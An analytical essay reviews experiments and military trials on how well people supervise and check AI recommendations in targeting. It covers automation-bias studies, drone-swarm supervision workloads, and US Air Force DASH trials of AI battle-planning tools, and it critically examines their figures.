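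In most of these laboratory tasks, the person looks at the same photograph or text as the AI. An officer who has information the software lacks could do better than the pooled results suggest.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Errors in automation affect professionals as well as students. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers software that helped them notice aircraft on conflicting paths. With reliable software, they detected conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With imperfect software, their performance dropped significantly. It was slightly worse when the software tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms, though the evidence for this was weak.

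In a second experiment published that year, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a simulated command-and-control task in which people chose which enemy target to engage and with which unit. Reliable automation made their decisions faster. When usually reliable automation failed, people lost more accuracy if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. Both experiments support the assistance claim for speed, but only when the automation is correct.

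More recent work with chatbots has found much the same thing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. The first had 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online, according to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. The participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with an obvious but wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

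People who had access to the assistant consulted it on more than half the trials. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They also became more confident after using it, even when they had made a mistake. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

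The assistant helped on average. At those rates, it raises accuracy as long as it's right more than about 38% of the time. But participants with a faulty assistant did worse than participants with none, so some of them must have given up answers they could have reached on their own. This is a problem for human review, which relies on people using their own judgment when the machine fails.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The payments and feedback changed overall performance but didn't eliminate the pattern. A reviewer in a headquarters rarely gets feedback that quickly, and after some strikes she may never get it.

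### Thirty seconds and two and a half

Time pressure could cause a reviewer to make more mistakes and to correct fewer of the machine's. Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested both effects with a 30-second limit. Correct AI advice made up for some of the accuracy that people lost to the deadline, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. The time limit reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news article about the experiments.

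This is some of the most direct evidence on how quickly review becomes less useful as reviewers get less time. In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If a deadline cut that to 48%, her review would still be worth having unless the delay lost about 24% of the remaining real targets, down from 30% without the deadline. The benefit would shrink, but not collapse as some critics of fast review expect. The number itself is unreliable for military use, because the experiment used a reasoning puzzle rather than drone video and tested only one deadline, which can't show how the benefit changes across different time limits. Thirty seconds may also be more time than an incoming missile allows.

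Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave people much less time. Their experiment, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded, used virtual reality to show 17 participants, with an average age of 24, a drone's view of a dark landscape. When an object appeared on the ground, they had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". A marker over each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it didn't. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong.

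Each person did 300 trials. In half of them, the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time. In the other half, it was right 90% of the time but took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, leaving the person about the same amount of time to respond. The last row of the table combines the reported accuracies with the AI's programmed reliability.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 78% | 90% |
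| Person, when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Person, when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Person with AI, overall (calculated) | about 79% | about 87% |

With the fast AI, the participants corrected half of its errors but changed 13% of its right answers to wrong ones, which left the pair about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone. They were about 3.9 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, above the 3.5 times needed to break even. With the slow AI, they caught more errors and spoiled fewer right answers, which raised the ratio to 6.3. But the slow AI was right 90% of the time, so they needed a ratio of 9 to break even, and the pair was about three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

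Baker and colleagues conclude instead that the timing of the advice determines how people fail. They argue that instant advice makes people comply before they have looked for themselves, whereas delayed advice reaches them after they have formed a view. The results are at least consistent with this, because people went along more often with the mistakes of the less reliable AI. But the experiment changed speed and reliability together, so it can't separate their effects. The methods section also describes the blocks at one point as alternating between low and high workload, although elsewhere the workload is constant, so it's harder to be sure what differed between the blocks.

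The sample of errors is also small, since at 90% reliability each person would have seen only about 15 wrong answers from the slow AI. Baker and colleagues report no condition without AI, so it isn't clear how well people would have done alone in such poor light. They don't give average response times either, so the experiment measures accuracy under a deadline but not how much time the person's decision added.

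Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the answers of up to eight participants. When the AI was wrong, the eight-person teams scored 74% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. They attribute the gap to people making the same mistakes because they followed the same false cue. But that doesn't explain these scores well, because a majority vote among people who are each right half the time wouldn't improve accuracy even if their errors were unrelated. The simulation produced millions of team decisions, but they all came from the same 17 people, who never worked together.

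### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task in a larger experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds per round.

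After each question, most participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively trained and tested and others as still in testing. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance that they would switch to follow the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

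Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, and someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer to an adviser's. People who got every practice round right switched answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

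The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure either. Switching was three or four percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last. Horowitz and Kahn report no response times.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to see whether military training makes a difference (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

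Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people accepted wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and a few other differences.

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%. The adjustment should account for some of that, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

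The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-judged trust. Relying on such labels is sensible if they are accurate, but here the label carried no information. The same habit would mislead an officer whose well-tested system had met conditions its testers never tried.

Kahn and colleagues found no such difference in what they call algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice from a machine. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%. Those figures look far too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, 236 cadets would produce about 520 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept their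 answers for reasons other than distrust.

Cadets are future officers, but they haven't yet spent years working with targeting systems or under commanders who want results. Kahn and colleagues describe their findings as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The earlier studies of soldiers and cadets that they cite mostly concern attitudes to AI. They want to repeat the test with noncommissioned officers and with mid- or late-career officers. Experience might make them quicker to spot a bad recommendation, or more used to accepting good ones.

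Conditions were also easy for the cadets in some ways. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for boredom to become much of a problem, and no lives depended on the answers. Cadets earned a little course credit for finishing, whether or not they were right. Higher stakes could make a reviewer more careful, but they usually come with fatigue and pressure from superiors.

The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer who reviews a proposed target sees the machine's conclusion first. The cadets saw every aircraft, so the test couldn't measure how often people overlook something because the software didn't flag it. An officer working from a ranked list can make that mistake as well as accept a wrong recommendation, so her error rate could be well above the cadets' 8%.

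## Experiments with one operator supervising many machines

The West Point cadets judged one aircraft at a time. An operator with a dozen drones also has to choose which one to look at, and a drone that needs attention may have to wait while she handles another. How many machines she can manage depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. They calculate it from two times. The neglect time is how long a machine can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up:

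fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can search for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's attention to get a new search area. The fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10. The operator gives each drone its minute in turn and returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

She could manage ten only under perfect conditions, because she would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit her to seven drones. Two drones may also need her at once, so that one has to queue, or she may not notice that a drone needs her at all. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the formula as waiting time:

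fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits an average of two minutes before she turns to it, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4 (9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4).

In earlier simulations, including one by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, single operators controlled from one to 12 drones, depending partly on how much the drones could do by themselves. To find out how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them serving officers or in officer training, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

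Most of the waiting occurred because participants didn't notice that a drone needed attention. For example, they forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. These lapses accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The rest was time spent in queues, or working out a solution and sending it to the drone.

Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the software people used. One version warned of upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. People using it spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Software meant to relieve an operator can evidently reduce the number of machines she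 can handle.

The percentages are rough, since only three people used each version. Nobody supervised more than four drones, so the experiment can't show how long the waits would be with 10 or 40. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit on how many machines a person could control, not as an exact prediction.

### Approval compared with veto

In three of the versions, the operator was in the loop because a drone couldn't arm or fire its weapon until she told it to. In the fourth, she was on the loop, an arrangement engineers call management by exception. Once the drone met the rules of engagement, the software armed and fired the weapon automatically unless she vetoed it within 30 seconds.

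The veto version had the smallest drop in fan-out, 36%. The fairest comparison is with a version that showed the same timeline but left arming and firing to the operator. Operators with the veto spent less time on each drone that needed help, but the time lost to not noticing that a drone needed help showed no statistically significant difference across the four versions.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for an operator's attention, but didn't report whether operators vetoed the right shots. If a drone fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, nobody can tell from the record whether the operator agreed with it or was looking at another drone. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, also makes veto systems look better than they are, because a drone that fires without review counts as one that didn't need attention.

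The veto also depends on the shots being spread out over time. If ten drones reach their targets at the same moment, an operator with a 30-second window has three seconds for each. If she spent the whole window checking one target properly, the other nine attacks would go ahead unreviewed, as the system's design allows.

### One commander and a swarm in a mock town

Fan-out is based on each machine needing its own share of a person's attention. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier experiments, workload rose as people took on more ground robots. A swarm is different because its machines coordinate with each other and take orders as a group. If a one-minute order directs a group of ten drones, an operator with a fan-out of ten can manage ten groups, or 100 drones.

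The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this idea in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's part in the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A swarm commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots around a mock town that the commander couldn't see directly. Printed tags stood for enemy fighters, civilians, bombs and pieces of intelligence, and the robots had to find them and respond.

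Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. The commanders rated their own workload at an average of 33 out of 100.

The overload was intermittent. On the day when important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The longest continuous overload in any shift lasted four and a quarter minutes and occurred the next day, while the communications network kept failing.

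The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload, which one of the two commanders considered the largest part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single simulated aircraft. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so a soldier with a week's training might find the same swarm much harder to command.

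The claim of 100 robots also needs qualification. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 after 30 simulated ones joined. The shift with the most vehicles had two commanders, who split their part of the town between them. In every shift with real vehicles, other people swapped batteries and watched for safety. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who set the objectives and a separate swarm operator.

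Still, one person did direct dozens of real machines at once, far more than the four in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. This was probably possible because the commander mainly had to decide which tasks to start and when. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift, and the commander launched it in phases as information came in. To add a task, the commander could point to a building and order a survey of it. Software then chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), from the same programme, describes a further step, in which the operator draws on a touchscreen where the rovers should be and they spread out to match. Drawing the area need not take longer for 100 rovers than for ten.

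At Fort Campbell, people hardly had to identify targets, which is the hardest part of approving a strike. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked it up in a table and triggered the required response. Because the tag supplied the identification, nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel.

The commanders had more trouble when they had to deal with vehicles one by one. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the software assigned both kinds to the same tasks. One commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander later described feeling "red lined" when the work required continual orders of this kind. Of the commanders' tasks, this was probably the most like approving individual strikes, because it required many separate decisions that could each hurt someone.

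### Swarm trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials have mostly used far fewer machines, and the armies and companies behind them have published little about workload or decision times. The British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones in 2026, according to Dstl, the government laboratory that ran the project with industry. The army was mainly interested in tasks such as reconnaissance. British, American and Australian troops also tested swarm tactics on Salisbury Plain in June, launching up to six drones at once to scan an area, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. Such trials can show that group commands work in the field, but reconnaissance doesn't test how people approve strikes.

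Swarm Aero (2026), an American company, announced that a single operator had used its software to run seven different air and sea platforms through a whole kill chain at a US Navy exercise in Key West, Florida, and that all three live shots had hit their targets. The company sells the software, and its announcement gives no figures for the operator's workload or for how long the operator considered each shot. In any case, one operator could easily approve three shots one by one.

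The Pentagon wants to go much further, and in January 2026 it announced a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) describes the goal as swarms that can make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention. Later phases include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. In November the department reported progress on what appears to be the same project. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official as saying that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The two descriptions are compatible if the operator chooses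 the mission, but harder to reconcile if she must also approve every strike.

Ukrainian forces already use small drone swarms in combat. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes two systems that keep a person involved in different ways. In Swarmer's system, an operator finds a target with a scout drone, and two bombers then attack it automatically. Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025 and says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. In Sine Engineering's system, Pasika, drones fly to an area by themselves and circle until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike.

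A Ukrainian soldier who uses Pasika says it has stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown individually. This is one user's impression, but it is plausible because the drones are already overhead when the operator decides, which saves flying time while he still chooses the targets. Small drones can otherwise need up to six people each to control and maintain, so much of this work could be automated while people still approve strikes.

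The Russian state arms company Rostec claims to have tested ten loitering munitions, drones that circle until they dive onto a target, under one operator. According to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, one drone finds a target and sends its position to the rest, the operator confirms the target, and all ten attack together. If the claim is true, a single approval covers ten weapons.

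### Approvals grow with the number of targets

Rostec's arrangement shows that approval can scale to many weapons if they share a target, but it can't easily scale to many targets. Suppose one operator directs 100 drones in ten groups, and each group needs a one-minute order every hour. Setting goals for the whole swarm takes her ten minutes an hour. If each drone also finds one possible target an hour, and she needs two minutes to check each target, the checks take 200 minutes. That is full-time work for more than three people, and at least five if nobody should be busy more than 70% of the time.

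Better autonomy won't close this gap. It lets a drone fly longer without new orders, so one operator can steer more drones, but each drone still has to stop for the operator's approval whenever it finds something to hit. Better cameras would probably make these stops more frequent. None of the trials measured this limit directly, because the swarms were small, the targets were few or the tags were printed in advance. The evidence for the limit is mainly the arithmetic, with some support from Cummings and Mitchell's 12-participant study and the overloaded commander at Fort Campbell.

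The number of drones one officer can supervise depends on the swarm's task. She could approve every strike by 100 drones that are hunting three missile launchers. If the same drones met a column of 80 vehicles, checking each vehicle for two minutes would take her two hours and 40 minutes. She could approve the whole column as a single target in two minutes, but she would then be setting the drones a goal rather than approving each strike, and the software would have to recognise any ambulance in the column.

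## Military trials of AI planning and targeting tools

Drone-swarm trials have produced few figures on how long people take to decide. The US Air Force has published more about software that helps staff plan strikes, which it tested in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, teams of programmers get about two weeks to build tools for part of the planning. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle, try the tools in simulations.

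The results support the claim that people plan faster with AI than without it. They provide much less evidence about how much time human review adds, because most of the published figures compare people working alone with software working alone.

### DASH 1: deciding what can be done

In an Air Force trial in April 2025, AI tools had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as an enemy unit to strike or a friendly one to resupply. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that four company teams and one military team took part, along with American and Canadian battle managers.

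The battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar scenarios with them. Their average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid answers. Its errors were "on par with human error".

The sevenfold figure is unusually relevant because it describes people and software working together, so it should include the time people spent considering the software's answers. But the Air Force didn't publish the underlying times, and a fall from seven minutes to one would leave much more time for human judgment than a fall from 70 seconds to ten.

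Every crew also worked unaided first, so they had already practised when they got the tools. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, but it probably can't explain all of it. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

The July 2025 round covered choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained that this takes time because a single strike may need weapons from two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

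Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this by hand, then built their tools and revised them with the crews during 45-minute simulations. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. That is a reasonable way to test whether the tools help, but the figures in the release mostly describe the software. It made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but this is an estimate, and officials haven't reported a run with the change in place.

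Two months later Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less flattering. He told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

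Officials have also given different figures for the speed. Claude's figures imply that the AI produced a set of plans 120 times as fast as people did, or 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. If people took 16 minutes, the software would then have taken one minute rather than eight seconds. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different runs.

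### How the press release and the general can both be right

Software can be "on par" with human battle managers and still produce many plans that aren't "viable". If 30% of the managers' own plans were unworkable, for example, software that matched them would fail just as often. The Air Force didn't publish the human error rate for DASH 2, so outsiders can't tell how high a standard "on par" was.

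The number of plans also matters, because software that is as accurate as people will produce more bad plans if it produces more plans overall. Suppose both get 70% of their options right. If people offer 20 options, six are bad. If the software offers 30 times as many, 180 of its 600 are bad, which leaves 174 more bad plans to keep away from the commander.

The mistakes may also be harder to spot. Anyone would notice a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, but a reviewer who doesn't know how a missile is guided may not notice that it can't see through cloud. Breaking Defense points out that correcting subtle errors takes more expertise. A tool can therefore match people's error rate and still need a more skilled reviewer.

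Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans work. He didn't say how long that check takes, though it could determine whether the software saves any time. By his figures, checking all ten machine plans would take longer than writing three by hand if each check took more than about 95 seconds. A battle manager who checked only the best-looking plan could spend ten minutes on it and still finish sooner.

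AI tools from two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reading the options for one problem would take 50 minutes. The tools ranked the options by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the evolving situation, and an officer without time to read them all would have to rely largely on that ranking to choose a plan.

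If 70% of the options are valid and the bad ones are scattered at random, the chance that all of the top five are valid is only 17%, rising to 59% if 90% are valid. A good ranking should do better, but a tool that ignores cloud could do much worse, because infrared weapons might fill the top of the list on an overcast day. Comparing the top five plans wouldn't reveal that mistake.

Claude was confident that developers could fix such problems if they had more than two weeks. The 70% figure supports him, since one change would apparently have removed more than two-thirds of that tool's errors. It also shows how much one thing the programmers overlooked can affect a score.

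### DASH 3: drawing up whole courses of action

In September 2025, seven teams built tools to draw up complete courses of action. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some of their problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

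Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48% of which judges considered "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best scored 97% on the same measure. These results look much better than those Claude had described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant outputs).

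Ohlund qualified the comparison himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and outside their usual training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The battle managers also worked from unfamiliar, unclassified approximations of the data they normally use.

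People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included statistics on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The developers of the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent format beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The tool's 97% was partly due to this human preparation, and the people's 48% was for unfamiliar work done in a hurry. Experienced planners working on familiar problems might do much better.

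DASH 3 also didn't fully test the kind of mistake Claude had used as his example. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, such as an airfield closure. This tested whether a plan could cope with a closed runway, but not necessarily whether the software would account for cloud blocking a missile's sensor.

Henley doesn't explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. She also gives no scores for the other tools, and picking the best tool after the scores are in tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose seven tools all produce viable plans 85% of the time, and judges score each tool on 30 plans. The top score would average about 93% through luck alone. The number of plans behind the reported 97% isn't public, so the size of this effect is unknown. Choosing the top scorer makes sense if the Air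 Force means to buy a tool, but it should then test that tool again on new problems.

Even if the 97% is accurate, a human reviewer could still improve the results. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who treats both kinds of error as equally bad has to be more than 32 times as likely to overrule a bad plan as a good one. People who got only 48% of their own plans right might still manage this, because judging a finished plan is a different task from writing one. An officer who struggles to plan a ship's defence in 19 minutes may quickly notice that a proposed jammer is out of range. DASH 3's published results don't include how well people judged the software's plans.

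Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so someone still had to finish them. If that took her five minutes, the whole job would take about six minutes instead of one, still far less than 19. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

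### Linking the tools together

The first three rounds each tested one kind of decision. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three such decisions in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified things that might need a response, a second matched them with available forces, and a third turned the matches into courses of action. Different companies built the tools in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

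Ohlund calls the experiment "a critical step toward securing decision advantage" in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), he says the analysis is still under way but early trends resemble the previous results. Neither article includes accuracy figures.

Those figures matter more when each tool's output becomes the next tool's input. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and any mistake spoils the plan, the plan will be right about 73% of the time. At 97% each, it will be right about 91% of the time. An officer who sees only the final plan may also find it hard to notice a mistake in the initial identification.

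Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking. With the tool, they could complete five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. This is one officer's impression, and some of the gain may come from a week's practice. Ten minutes is also much longer than the seconds the earlier tools took to produce plans. People may have spent most of that time reading, checking and deciding. If so, faster software would hardly help.

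The Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Henley's fuller account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes runs with and without the companies' tools but gives no results for speed or accuracy. Ohlund wants future rounds to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but would make a single score such as 97% harder to interpret.

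### Twenty people and two thousand

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that came out of Project Maven. The corps improved it through regular exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The software picks out possible targets and sends each strike request to the people who have to approve it.

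Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team spent months interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched an exercise in June 2023.

She doesn't define "performance", though. It could mean targets per hour, time per target or something else, and the corps could match the older cell on one measure but not on others. The cell in Iraq was also fighting a war, while the corps was in an exercise. Readers can therefore infer little from the hundredfold reduction in staff about how carefully anyone checked a target or how often the cell was right.

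Much of the saving probably came from moving information faster. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software eliminated the gathering time, the work would take 3% as long without anyone thinking less about a target. This is good evidence for human-machine teaming, and the brigade whose paratroopers read grid references aloud from notebooks could gain in a similar way.

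The army's next goal would put more pressure on judgment. Leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. That would allow 72 seconds per decision if all 20 people in a cell did nothing but decide, or 3.6 seconds if one officer had to make every decision. Probasco, who reports the goal, doesn't say who would do the deciding or how the army would measure quality.

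Soldiers in the exercises controlled the algorithms by monitoring how well they performed. Some noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Intervening only then can stop many errors at once without delaying every target while the software is working well. This only works if operators see enough results to notice a decline and judge it correctly. In a DARPA test that The War Zone also describes, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

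Officers may not be able to tell from a program's confidence score that it is wrong. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an older Air Force test of a program trained to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. When testers asked it to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only 25% of the time, but its confidence in its choices was about 90%. Current software may do far better, but officers still can't judge a confidence score without knowing whether it is reliable in new conditions.

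More recent figures for Maven describe its speed or capacity, not its accuracy. According to the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 with them. The higher figure is equivalent to one target every 17 seconds over 24 hours. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check Maven's output is eroding. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either. Neither Manson nor CSIS offers a test comparing careful and hurried checks.

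### The comparison still missing

The table lists the published times and accuracy for the Air Force experiments. It uses figures from officials and participants where the press releases give none.

| Experiment | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No time published | Errors on par with people's | Average decision time cut to a seventh |
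| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 8 seconds for ten plans; accuracy on par | "Much faster", with no time published |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking, by one account | No figure | Five or six taskings in the same time, by the same account |
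| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The last column matters most for the dispute over speed and control, but it has no accuracy figures and doesn't separate the time people spent checking from time spent on everything else.

The person in these experiments usually isn't the one who approves the strike. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, and prepares options for the commander who has it. If the battle manager hands over ten plans instead of three, the commander may take longer to choose, and none of the published results include that delay.

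The Air Force designed the scenarios, ran the experiments and announced the results. Claude and Ohlund were fairly open about the weaknesses, so there is no particular reason to suspect that officials hid bad results. But the Air Force kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the same company's tool did well twice. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that there was "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's wider effort to link its forces. It also found that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for that effort or tracked progress towards them.

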